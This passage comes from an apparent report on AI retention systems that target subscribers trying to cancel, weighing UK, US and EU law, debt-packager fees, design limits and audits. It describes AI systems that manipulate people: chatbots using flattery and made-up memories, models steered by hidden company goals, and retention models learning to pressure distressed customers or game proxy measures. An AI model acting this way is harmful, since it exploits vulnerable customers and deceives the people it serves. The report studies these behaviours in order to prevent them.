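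Suppose the cash-advance app tells departing customers that a half-price offer ends tonight, when it is always available. Sixty customers stay, and each saves more in overdraft charges than she pays in fees. The false deadline still fails a technique test. If the app instead describes the offer accurately, and the sixty customers who stay would have been better off leaving, the practice passes a technique test but may fail an outcome test.

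Technique is usually easier to prove, because a regulator can read the screen without seeing anyone's bank records. But a test of technique can miss why a company keeps producing such screens. The DSA Observatory argues that existing EU laws address influences on particular choices and neglect the conflict of interest of a company that profits by extracting time, attention and money from its users. A system rewarded for retention could send thousands of individually lawful messages and still leave many customers worse off.

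### The UK's Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is mainly an outcome test. It has three cross-cutting rules, which apply to everything a financial firm does for retail customers. The firm must:

- act in good faith towards them
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm
- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives

More detailed rules cover four outcomes. Under "products and services", the cash-advance app must suit the customers it is meant for. Under "price and value", the £8 fee must be reasonable for what customers get. "Consumer understanding" covers whether they can make informed decisions from the information in the app, and "consumer support" covers whether they can get help, complain or leave.

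The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) treats exploiting customers' behavioural biases as a sign of bad faith. Its examples include people's tendency to overvalue immediate effects and undervalue later ones. An offer of "half price today" can exploit this tendency by drawing attention away from next year's fees. The guidance is especially critical of firms that take advantage of people in difficult or stressful situations. It also warns against using AI in ways that could harm consumers, for instance by producing systematically worse results for some groups without an objective justification.

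One of the guidance's examples of foreseeable harm is a customer who cannot cancel because the process is unclear or difficult. Firms should avoid sludge and unreasonable exit fees, and should check whether they act faster when it benefits them than when it benefits the customer. They may still use "appropriate friction" to give people time to understand their options.

Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm acting reasonably could have expected it, given what it knew or should have known. The company's knowledge therefore matters a great deal here, although it had no bearing on consent in the gambling case. If a failed payment triggers the app's save offer, the company can hardly argue that it had no sign of the customer's financial trouble.

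The Duty does not require a firm to act only in the customer's interest or to give up its profit. The firm does not have to tell her about a cheaper competitor. If she insists on a choice it considers harmful, it does not have to stop her, but it should make sure she understands the risks. She cannot sue the firm simply for breaching the Duty, but she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can fine the firm.

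### Responsibility for AI under the FCA's rules

The FCA relies on its existing rules to regulate AI and does not plan to write extra ones. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the FCA's board and published in July, concluded that those rules are basically sound but will become harder to apply as people hand more decisions to AI.

One risk Mills describes is that AI could give each customer the prompts and friction that work best on her, much like the hypernudges discussed earlier. An assistant that appears neutral could discourage her from switching because the company has optimised it for revenue.

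Mills also examined the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a financial firm and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. The regime works well when AI recommends and a person decides. It is harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, and hardest when AI acts continuously while people monitor the results. In that last case, the executive is still accountable but may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. The delivery-app messaging system described earlier was close to this case.

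*Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, November 2026) gives firms further advice on AI systems that can take actions as well as give information. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and how to control them. So the cash-advance company could not blame a software supplier for a guilt-inducing message.

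The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A firm should know how to recognise an agent, establish what the customer has authorised it to do and help if something goes wrong. If a cancellation request comes from an agent, a quick check of its authority seems reasonable, but requiring the customer to phone during office hours would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

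### Deception, unfairness and abuse in the US

The US has no general equivalent of the Consumer Duty. The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in most industries, and a separate law also bans abusive practices in consumer finance.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, a customer whose payment has just failed might take "Stay and keep your safety net" to mean that she can get an advance next month. If the app has already ruled that out, the message is probably deceptive.

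A practice is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC decision against the pest-control company Orkin, which had raised renewal fees for about 207,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed fee. The small increases totalled more than $7 million. A company therefore cannot defend a practice just by pointing out that the average customer loses 96p.

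The second condition is harder to meet for retention offers. Someone who sees the full price and can cancel with one click can usually avoid paying it, even if she later regrets staying, but a customer who must repay an advance before she can cancel cannot. Unfairness is therefore a strong argument against obstruction but a weak one against honest offers that turn out badly. It is also weak against emotional pressure, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

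Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC has found it harder to win refunds in cases that rest only on general unfairness or deception. Refunds are easier to win when a company has broken a more specific law, such as ROSCA, which covers recurring online charges.

The ban on abusive practices dates from 2010 and comes closer to the idea of exploitation. A financial company breaks it by materially interfering with a customer's ability to understand a product's terms. It also breaks it by taking unreasonable advantage of any one of these:

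- the customer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- her inability to protect her own interests when choosing or using it
- her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests

None of these requires proof of substantial injury. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the ban, accused the payday lender ACE Cash Express of creating false urgency to push borrowers who could not repay into new loans. A graphic in the company's training manual showed borrowers moving in a circle from one loan to the next. ACE agreed to pay $10 million in refunds and penalties.

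A similar case would be less likely today. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its policy statement on abusive practices, dropped many pending cases and told staff to focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Congress also cut the limit on the agency's funding by nearly half. But the ban is still law, and state attorneys general can enforce it. California also has its own ban on abusive financial practices.

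### The EU's ban on AI that exploits vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act combines technique and outcome. It bans a practice that has all of these elements:

- A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses one.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person with that vulnerability.
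- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or effect" mean that the company need not have intended any of this. An uplift model that learned by itself to pressure customers whose payments had failed could therefore meet the third element, even if nobody at the company knew it was doing so.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices give the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation with adverts for predatory financial products. The adverts work because these people may be desperate, and the products cause them serious financial harm. Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover people who are temporarily unemployed or over-indebted, which strengthens the case that it covers customers in arrears. It does not cover people on the basis of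 loneliness, because anyone can experience it.

The guidelines accept that a financial company can lawfully use information about customers' finances to protect and support those who are vulnerable. The cash-advance app could therefore use its list of probably distressed customers to waive their fees, but it might break the law if it used the list to press them to stay.

Significant harm may be the hardest element to prove. The example in the guidelines concerns a predatory product, and an £8 subscription is not obviously predatory. But a regulator could consider the customer's circumstances and the cumulative effect, so a fee that repeatedly pushed her into overdraft might count as significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts will make the final decision.

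The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the rest of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, but the ban does not depend on those provisions.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

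Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover any company that deals with consumers online, whereas an existing EU ban with similar wording covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and has large exceptions. Article 10 comes with a list of designs that would always be unlawful, which the Commission could extend. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require proof of significant harm.

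Since June 2026, a narrower EU rule has required member countries to stop companies from using manipulative interfaces when selling financial services online. Each country must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, asking people again about a choice they have made, and making it harder to end a service than to join. Protection can therefore differ between countries. Article 10 would replace this rule, though countries could still set stricter standards for financial services.

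Article 13's ban on harmful personalised prices protects minors and vulnerable customers only if the company is reasonably certain that they belong to one of those groups. Suppose the app raised the fee from £8 to £11 for the 1,600 customers its model flagged as distressed, 700 of them correctly. The company could argue that a flag that is correct only 44% of the time does not make it reasonably certain about any of them. That argument would be much weaker for a customer who had told the chatbot that she could not pay her rent.

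Article 12 would restrict adverts based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things about someone. A company could not aim such adverts at people it knew to be minors, or use sensitive data such as health information to target anyone. These limits would not cover data on missed payments. The wider ban on adverts that exploit vulnerability could have covered it, but that ban was omitted.

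The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches that affect much of the EU. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### Six replies to an overdrawn customer

The table shows how current law applies to the overdrawn customer who asks the cash-advance app's chatbot to cancel her subscription, assuming that she subscribed online and that the app has FCA authorisation in the UK. "Settled" means the law or official guidance gives a fairly clear answer, and "arguable" means a regulator or court could reasonably decide either way.

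| The app's reply | UK | US | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel at once | Settled: lawful | Settled: lawful | Settled: lawful |
| Free pause, after which the fee restarts | Arguable: the company should expect some people to forget | Settled: lawful if she clearly agreed to the restart | Arguable: clear terms help, but the pause may still exploit her situation |
| Discount with clear terms | Arguable: depends on the harm the company could foresee | Arguable: probably not unfair, possibly abusive | Arguable: depends on distortion and significant harm |
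| Phone call during office hours | Settled: a breach unless there is a good reason for it | Arguable: probably not a "simple" way to cancel | Arguable: depends partly on national rules |
| True but emotional appeal | Arguable: riskier if the app targets people in distress | Arguable: probably lawful beside a working cancel button | Arguable: stronger case if it causes serious financial harm |
| Free debt advice | Settled: lawful and often expected | Settled: lawful | Settled: lawful |

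Debt advice is safe only if the app does not use it to delay cancellation. Requiring a customer to read three pages about budgeting before she can leave adds a step, however good the advice is.

The discount, which could cost her £84 over the next year, is the hardest case. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA could examine whether the company knew about her overdraft, whether it had evidence that similar customers benefited and whether it had a better option, such as a fee waiver. Clear terms would help the company but would not decide the outcome.

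In the US, the same clear terms would probably defeat an unfairness claim because she could have avoided the cost. An abuse claim would be stronger if the app had timed the offer to her failed payment. A regulator would still have to show that she could not protect her interests and that the company took unreasonable advantage of that. Being short of money would not by itself prove either.

An EU regulator relying on the AI Act would need evidence that the system distorted her decision. If she wanted to keep the advances and the discount made them affordable, it only changed what was worth buying. The regulator's case would be stronger if the system had learned that overdrawn customers accept almost anything that lowers today's bill, but £84 might still not count as significant harm.

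The Digital Fairness Act would matter most for the emotional appeal and the added steps. Under Article 10, a regulator could argue, without tracing what happened to customers' finances, that the design was likely to manipulate them. The Act would help less with an honest discount, since the screen offering it might not manipulate anyone.

### Therapy apps

Most therapy apps fall outside these financial rules. The Consumer Duty covers firms authorised to provide financial services and related activities, so it does not normally apply to a £60 monthly subscription for counselling. The US ban on abusive practices is also limited to consumer finance. If an app lends customers money to pay for treatment, financial rules may cover the loan but not the therapy.

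General consumer law still applies. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act bans misleading and aggressive practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In the US, the FTC used its powers over deception and unfairness against BetterHelp and Cerebral. But neither regulator enforces a general duty to deliver good outcomes, so an app that honestly persuades a recovered patient to keep paying faces less legal risk than a lender that does something similar.

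The AI Act applies across industries, so it covers therapy apps. A long-term mental illness may count as a disability, and some patients will also be in a difficult economic situation. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would be more useful here than in lending, because therapy apps hold health information. A company might argue that an offer made to stop an existing customer from cancelling is not an advert.

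### Vagueness, cost and withdrawal

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance which practices these laws prohibit. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws on dark patterns use words such as "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort", which leaves subscription services unsure what they may do. Article 10 would keep three of these five terms. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but want parts of it clarified.

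British financial firms have a similar complaint. TheCityUK, an industry body, reports that its members want to know how the Consumer Duty applies to specific uses of AI. *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Investment Week, 2026) argues that the FCA's findings on good and poor uses of AI reveal little about what the regulator expects.

Regulators can reply that precise rules are easy to evade. If a law banned only making customers cancel by phone, a company could make them use a chat service with a two-hour queue instead. Examples make broad standards easier to follow. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA published more of them for AI agents on 30 November. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that a single regulation would reduce uncertainty by replacing 27 national versions of the current law. That would reduce differences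 between countries, but companies would still need to know what "manipulate" means.

Another objection is cost. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, warns that premature rules on AI agents could slow down useful products. In its consultation paper *Consumer Duty* (2026), the FCA concedes that the Duty has sometimes caused unnecessary cost and uncertainty, particularly for wholesale firms, which mostly deal with other businesses. It plans to clarify the Duty's scope in early 2027 and replace its 2022 guidance, but it isn't proposing to weaken the core protection for retail customers.

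Regulation has benefits as well as costs. The FCA credits its use of the Duty with an extra £4 billion a year in interest for savers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per EU resident. Neither figure isolates retention practices, so they support consumer protection in general more than any particular rule about save offers.

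Rules that protect distressed customers may lead companies to stop serving them, and this is the objection that matters most to those customers. Suppose the cash-advance app makes £2 a month from each distressed customer after covering unpaid advances and other costs. If the rules require extra checks and fee waivers that cost £3 a month per customer, the app loses money on the group and may close their accounts. A customer who would pay £12 a month in bank charges without the app could then be worse off.

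Experience with payday loans suggests that withdrawing credit is not always harmful. After the FCA capped the price of these loans in 2015, lenders turned away more applicants. In a 2017 review, the FCA estimated that the cap saved 760,000 borrowers a total of £150 million a year. It found no evidence that people refused loans had become more likely to use illegal lenders, and most of those refused thought they were better off. But being refused a new loan is different from losing an advance that a customer was relying on for this month's rent.

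The Consumer Duty gives customers some protection against the sudden withdrawal of a product. A firm can withdraw it, but under the FCA's guidance it should consider whether this will cause foreseeable harm, and give customers time and support to find an alternative. It should also contact the FCA if the change would significantly affect vulnerable customers. None of this obliges a company to keep lending at a loss, so a customer might get a month's notice and a link to a debt charity and still be unable to pay her rent.

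## Limits on what the system may optimise, know and do

The law does not clearly permit or forbid many replies to a distressed customer, so a company has to decide for itself what its retention system should do. It can limit the objective the system pursues, the data it uses and the actions it takes. Limiting only one of these often fails, because training pushes the system towards whatever the rules still allow.

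### A floor under each group's welfare

Marketers already put limits on uplift models. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) describes a system that estimates each customer's uplift and chooses whom to contact within set limits. In a simulation, it could contact at most 10% of customers, could give up at most 2% of the revenue from contacting everyone, and had to contact similar shares of two protected groups. At a subscription service, the method picked 6.5% of customers for a retention message, compared with 34.7% under the old rule, and the estimated retention rate was slightly higher. But none of these limits depends on whether customers end up better off.

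A limit that did could look like this:

maximise E[margin(π)]

subject to E[welfare(π) − welfare(baseline) | g] ≥ 0 for every protected group g

Here π is a policy, a rule for which customer gets which action, and E is the expected value. The company may earn as much as it can, provided that no protected group is worse off on average than under the baseline. For customers who have asked to cancel, the natural baseline is immediate cancellation. If the baseline were current practice, a company that already obstructs customers could continue to do so.

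Each group needs its own condition because customers can gain overall while one group loses. Suppose an offer from the cash-advance app leaves each of its 1,000 distressed customers £6 worse off and each of the other 9,000 £1 better off. The company earns £3 from each distressed customer and 50p from each of the others. It could withhold the offer from the 1,600 customers its model flags as distressed, but only 700 of them are distressed.

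| Who gets the offer | Company's margin | Distressed customers | Other customers | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | £7,500 | −£6,000 | +£9,000 | +£3,000 |
| Everyone the model does not flag | £4,950 | −£1,800 | +£8,100 | +£6,300 |
| Only customers who are not in distress | £4,500 | £0 | +£9,000 | +£9,000 |
| Nobody | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A rule that protected only total welfare would allow all four policies, and the company would send the offer to everyone. The group condition forbids this, and it also forbids relying on the model, because the model misses 300 distressed customers. Sending the offer only to customers who are not in distress would require knowing exactly who is in distress, so in practice the company would have to drop the offer or redesign it so that it didn't harm distressed customers.

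Some weaker conditions sound similar. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) points out that maximising total welfare gives a minority little weight. It proposes considering only policies where no alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off, and links this to the principle "first do no harm". Yet if the app can only send the offer to everyone or to nobody, sending it to everyone meets this condition, because sending nothing would hurt the other 9,000. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), which concerns pollution from power plants, adds a cost limit and picks the policy with the smallest gap between groups. Under that method the app would send nothing here, but a policy with a small gap can still leave some people worse off.

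Requiring the system to contact equal shares of each group can do harm. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) shows that maximising profit under a group fairness rule amounts to trading profit against an implied measure of welfare, which counts selection as good for members of the disadvantaged group. That makes sense if selection means getting a useful loan, but if it means getting an offer that costs a distressed customer £6, the rule pushes the company to harm more such customers.

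A group's average can also hide losses to some of its members. In the earlier example, a message kept 120 distressed customers, of whom 80 benefited and 40 did not. If each of the 80 saves £4 a month (a £12 bank charge less the £8 fee) and each of the 40 wastes £8, gains and losses both total £320 and the message just passes. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) describes a stricter condition that adds up only the losses and caps them. A cap of zero would protect the 40 but deprive the other 80 of their savings, so someone has to decide how much harm to some customers is acceptable for the sake of others.

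### Measures that can stand in for welfare

The company can't measure customers' welfare directly, so it has to use something it can measure. Any measure that affects the reward gives the system, and the people who run it, a reason to improve the number without helping the customer.

Missed essential bills are a good sign of hardship, but the app can detect them only in accounts the customer has linked. It could also lend her £50 to cover this month's electricity bill and leave her £50 short next month, after the measurement period has ended. A longer period would catch some of these shortfalls.

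Total cost is harder to manipulate if it includes everything the customer pays because of the product. If it covers only the subscription fee, the company can cut the fee and raise the charge for a fast transfer. An insurer can do the same by lowering the premium and raising the excess.

Use of the service is the weakest of these measures because notifications can raise it, as in the delivery-app campaign, and heavy use of a therapy app can mean that treatment isn't working.

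Combining measures makes them harder to game, since lending more to prevent a missed bill would show up as a higher total cost. The retention team should not choose the measures or the period, because its results depend on them.

### Which data the system may use

The simplest rule is to ban the retention system from using signs of distress. A company might delete failed payments from the model's data, but other variables can predict them. Suppose that 60% of the app's distressed customers took at least three advances last month, compared with 5% of the others. This group would contain 600 distressed customers and 450 others, so 57% of it would be in distress. On the earlier figures, the group's average uplift from the retention message is about 7.3 points, worth £1.75 per message, so the system would still learn to message them.

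The company could delete the number of advances too, but the time of day people log in might give similar information. The study of 140 telecom campaigns suggests that past responses to marketing may be enough on their own. Deletion also makes it harder to help these customers or to check whether the system is harming them.

The alternative is to use distress data only for protection. One model screens for signs of hardship, and the retention system cannot see its results. Before any message goes out, separate software checks the hardship list and, if the customer is on it, blocks everything except protective actions. The company also has to leave these customers out of the retention system's training data, or the system could learn to identify them from the pattern of blocked messages.

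This arrangement only works if "protective" is strictly defined, since a marketing team could apply the word to any discount. An action could reasonably count as protective if it reduces what the customer owes or gives her useful information, and does not depend on her staying. A fee waiver meets this test, but half price for three months in return for keeping the subscription does not. The arrangement makes misuse of the list a clear breach of a written rule, though it does not remove the detection dilemma.

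Never using what customers disclose about money problems for sales might also encourage them to ask for help. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* drew on a survey of 725 firms and research with 1,500 consumers. According to Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers*, many people who felt uncomfortable discussing their circumstances were embarrassed or worried about being offered a worse deal. Of those who did tell a firm, 58% said it gave them extra support. Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* also mentions fear of being treated differently. A company that never uses these disclosures for sales can truthfully promise that on the screen where it asks about money problems.

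When a system uses data to decide whom to help, people can change the data to qualify. Bong gives the example of a subsidised programme that helps some people build a credit record but does nothing for others or harms them. Applicants can improve their chances of getting in by becoming an authorised user on someone else's credit card, which does not change how much the programme would help them. A stricter cut-off keeps out people whom the programme would harm.

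But people differ in how easily they can change their records. In one of Bong's examples, one group can raise its apparent benefit by 0.90 and another by only 0.35. To avoid admitting anyone who would be harmed, the programme must set the cut-off at 0.90. People in the second group then qualify only if their true benefit is at least 0.55, so some who would benefit are left out because they had no friend with a good credit card. For cheap help such as a one-month fee waiver, it may be better to ask for little proof and accept that a few people will cheat.

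### Which actions the system may take

The FCA advises consumers that they can control a personal AI agent by approving each transaction or by letting it act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A company can control its retention system in the same two ways. Preset limits are more practical for routine offers, because staff who had to approve thousands of messages a day would probably stop reading them closely.

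The main limit is an approved list of offers, with fixed terms and wording. The CARRE prototype chose from a fixed list, but two of its six actions were long contracts. For each offer, the company should write down who benefits and who could lose, and leave the offer off the list if distressed customers are likely to lose.

The company can also limit the system to one save offer per cancellation, since each further screen makes some people give up on cancelling. Once a customer shows signs of hardship, the system should send no retention messages, but still send payment reminders, account notices and offers of unconditional relief.

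According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to have controls that work in real time and in stress situations. A check before each message meets the real-time requirement better than a monthly review. A stress situation might be a bank's computer failure that causes 5,000 of the app's customers to miss a payment on the same morning. A rule based on failed payments would treat them all as distressed, so a member of staff needs to be able to suspend it.

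The company has to change what the system counts as success, because limits on its actions do not make it do anything helpful. If the software scores £24 for each extra customer who stays and nothing for sending someone to free debt advice, it will not recommend the advice. The company could give it the same £24 score when a customer in difficulty reaches a free adviser, whether she stays or leaves. It should count only contacts that the adviser confirms with the customer's permission, because otherwise the system could score points by showing everyone a link. The £24 must also remain only a score. If the adviser paid it to the company, the company would have a reason to prefer whichever adviser paid most.

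### The ban on referral fees for debt packagers

That conflict of interest led the FCA to ban debt packagers from taking referral fees. These commercial advisers assess people in debt and refer them to companies that provide debt solutions, but usually provide none themselves. Before the ban, nearly all their income came from these fees. About 52,000 of the 1.7 million people who sought debt advice in the UK each year started with a debt packager.

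The FCA's *Debt Packagers* (2023) shows that the fees varied widely by solution. In 2019–2020, a packager typically earned £940 for an individual voluntary arrangement (IVA), a formal agreement to repay creditors over several years, and £1,340 for the Scottish equivalent. It earned about £250 for an informal debt management plan and nothing for a debt relief order, which can write off the debts of someone with little income and few assets.

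More than 20% of packagers' customers ended up in an IVA or its Scottish equivalent, compared with 5% of everyone who sought debt advice. Part of that gap could come from differences between the customers, so the FCA's review of individual files is better evidence. The FCA chose firms at random, and those firms served 85% of packagers' customers. It found evidence that the firm had broken the rules in 86% of the files. Some firms appeared to have altered income and spending figures so that customers would qualify for an IVA.

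The wrong debt solution can be expensive. In the FCA's illustration, someone who owes £30,000 pays £80 a month into an IVA that fails after three years. Of the £2,880 paid, £864 goes on fees, and the person still owes £27,984. Mortgage Solutions (2023) reports a real case in which an IVA cost a borrower £4,710 more than a debt relief order would have and took five years longer to clear the debt.

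The FCA had first tried policing the advice. It warned packagers in 2018 and debt advisers generally in 2020. It then reviewed files in which a firm had recommended something that earned it a fee, and found serious concerns in 90% of them. Some large packagers left the market or stopped trading under this pressure, but the problems continued at others. The FCA concluded that constant supervision would be a poor use of its resources, and it banned the fees from June 2023 for new firms and October 2023 for existing ones. The ban ended a model that, according to the FCA's *Financial watchdog bans referral fees for debt packagers to help struggling consumers*, rewarded firms for recommending "certain options that make them more money".

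Packagers and insolvency practitioners made several objections:

- The evidence of harm was hearsay from charities, and nobody had shown that customers were paying too much. The FCA answered that customers in debt often cannot tell whether advice was bad, so complaints and similar data are unreliable.
- The files came from a few bad firms. The FCA replied that it had sampled at random, and that the critics' own statistical method would put the rate of rule-breaking at about 89%.
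- Customers can leave an IVA they dislike. The FCA thought that few would, because they would lose the fees they had paid and owe their original creditors again.
- Debt charities were already stretched. The FCA noted that packagers already sent 46% of their customers to non-profit advisers, and that a public body was paying for more capacity.
- The new Consumer Duty would be enough. The FCA replied that existing rules had not stopped the poor advice, despite repeated warnings.

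The file review is strong evidence that packagers gave bad advice, but weaker evidence that the fees caused it. The FCA concentrated on recommendations that earned large fees and did not establish whether packagers gave better advice when they recommended a debt relief order. Still, packagers recommended the highest-paying solutions unusually often, and firms that depended on those fees had little reason to invest in better advice.

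A subscription company cannot give up its fees in the same way, but it can stop rewarding anyone for keeping a customer in hardship. It would set the retention software's score for keeping such a customer to zero and pay staff and suppliers no bonus for it. The FCA's rules also cover indirect payments, payments from related companies and outsourcing deals, because firms might otherwise have collected the same fee under another name. Similarly, a company that replaced its retention team's bonuses with a share of subscription revenue would still be rewarding the team for keeping these customers.

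### Plain answers from a chatbot

A language model needs further limits because it can write things that are not on any approved list. When a customer asks to cancel, a plain answer tells her whether the subscription has ended, what she still owes and what she will lose. For example, the model could write, "Your subscription has ended, so you won't pay the £8 due on Friday. You still owe £40 from your last advance."

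The company can put these limits in the model's standing instructions, for example by telling it to cancel at once, to mention at most one approved offer in the approved wording, and not to comment on the customer's feelings or progress. But a model may not follow its instructions reliably if training has rewarded it for something else. In the experiments on models trained for user approval, adding safety examples and filtering out harmful conversations each only partly worked. The company should therefore also train the model on plain answers to cancellation requests, and not reward it based on whether the customer then stays.

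It is safer still for ordinary software to detect the cancellation request and end the subscription, leaving the model only to word the confirmation. The software will sometimes miss a request, so the chat window should always have a cancel button. It may also cancel by mistake when a customer asks "What happens if I cancel?" and only wants to know. Asking the customer once to confirm, and allowing a few days to undo the cancellation, would prevent or correct most of these mistakes.

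### Warning the customer during the conversation

Customers could also use their own software to monitor what a chatbot tells them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were meant to contain a dark pattern, such as flattery or a made-up personal memory. After each of these ten, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

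In some groups, when a separate model detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog barked and showed a short prompt to think again. One group could dismiss the prompt, and another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups only learned about dark patterns beforehand.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered suggestions |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
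| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Half the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Requiring a written reply, which the researchers had expected to work best, brought no clear benefit, though with 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a modest one.

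People rarely noticed the manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a dark pattern, and the warnings did not make them more likely to flag one.

The detector matched the planned dark patterns 92% of the time in selection tests but about 80% of the time during the experiment, when people who got warnings saw roughly four false alarms each. Customers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. The participants also had no money at stake and were not trying to cancel anything, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to keep an £8 subscription.

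Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a company with other aims could use the monitor itself to steer people. If the monitor collected conversations, that company could also learn which users are easiest to sway. They want the monitor to run on the user's own device and independent auditors to check it. Even with the best warning, people followed more than half of the steered suggestions, so a warning would be a poor substitute for limits on the company's own chatbot.

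### What the limits cost

One objection to these limits is that they are paternalistic. If the app stops showing offers to a customer because a model classifies her as poor, the company is deciding for an adult who may be able to decide for herself. The objection is weaker if the limits restrict only what the company pushes at her. She could still open a page listing every offer, with the full cost of each, and choose a discount. She should also be able to see that the company has put her on the hardship list and ask to come off it.

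Customers will also miss some useful offers. A ban on retention messages could cost each of the 80 customers who benefited from the earlier message £4 a month. The company could reduce these losses by responding to a failed payment with a neutral notice explaining how to cancel, pause or ask for a waiver.

Help is expensive when the model flags many customers by mistake. Waiving one month's fee for all 1,600 flagged customers would cost £12,800, or 16% of the app's monthly income, and £7,200 of that would go to people who are not in distress. Offering the waiver only to flagged customers who ask for it would cost less, but would miss those too embarrassed to ask.

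Like legal rules, limits on the system may lead companies to drop poor customers. A company could even satisfy the group condition by closing every distressed customer's account, because no such group would be left to harm. To prevent this, the company should count everyone who was a customer when the policy began, including those it has since dropped. This does not protect applicants it turns away.

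If protections turned a £2 monthly profit on each distressed customer into a £1 loss, as in the earlier example, serving all 1,000 would lose the app £1,000 a month. It could recover this by charging each of the other 9,000 customers about 11p more a month. A competitor that turned distressed people away could undercut it by that amount, so the protections are easier to sustain if a regulator imposes them on every company in the market.

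## How to audit a retention system

A company that limits its retention system still has to check whether the system stays within those limits and whether customers are better off. An auditor can examine the screens and messages customers get, the company's internal records, or what happens to customers afterwards. The screens and messages are the easiest to check, and the effects on customers are the hardest.

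### Counting the steps to leave

In a sludge audit, an auditor joins a service, cancels it, and records how many screens, clicks, required answers and minutes each process took. If joining the invented cash-advance app takes four minutes and leaving takes 25, the company has to explain the difference.

The auditor needs to test several kinds of account. An auditor who used only a new account with no debt would have missed that Cleo barred users from cancelling while they had an advance outstanding. Trying indirect requests such as "I can't afford this any more" also helps, because software that looks for the word "cancel" may answer them with an offer.

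Averages can hide the worst delays. If nine customers in ten cancel in 40 seconds and the tenth waits two days for an identity check, the median is 40 seconds. An auditor can use the company's logs to find how long the slowest cancellations took and how many people gave up.

Counting the steps needed to cancel doesn't show whether a step protects anyone, because an insurer's warning about driving uninsured and a message that makes the customer feel guilty each add one screen. An auditor also sees only the screens the system selects for them, which may differ from those it shows to someone whose last payment failed.

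### Matched testers and simulated customers

An auditor can test whether a system treats distressed customers differently by giving it pairs of test customers who are alike except for signs of distress. If the system relies on account data, each pair needs two accounts with the same history, except that one has a failed payment. The company can create these accounts easily, but an outside auditor would need its help. If a chatbot reacts only to what customers tell it, changing one sentence in the customer's message may be enough.

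Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, wrote 540 everyday scenarios with two options each and recorded which option each of 15 language models recommended. They then instructed each model to get customers to take the other option, as a company might in instructions that customers never see. Some customers wrote that money was "extremely tight", while matched customers wrote that it was not an issue.

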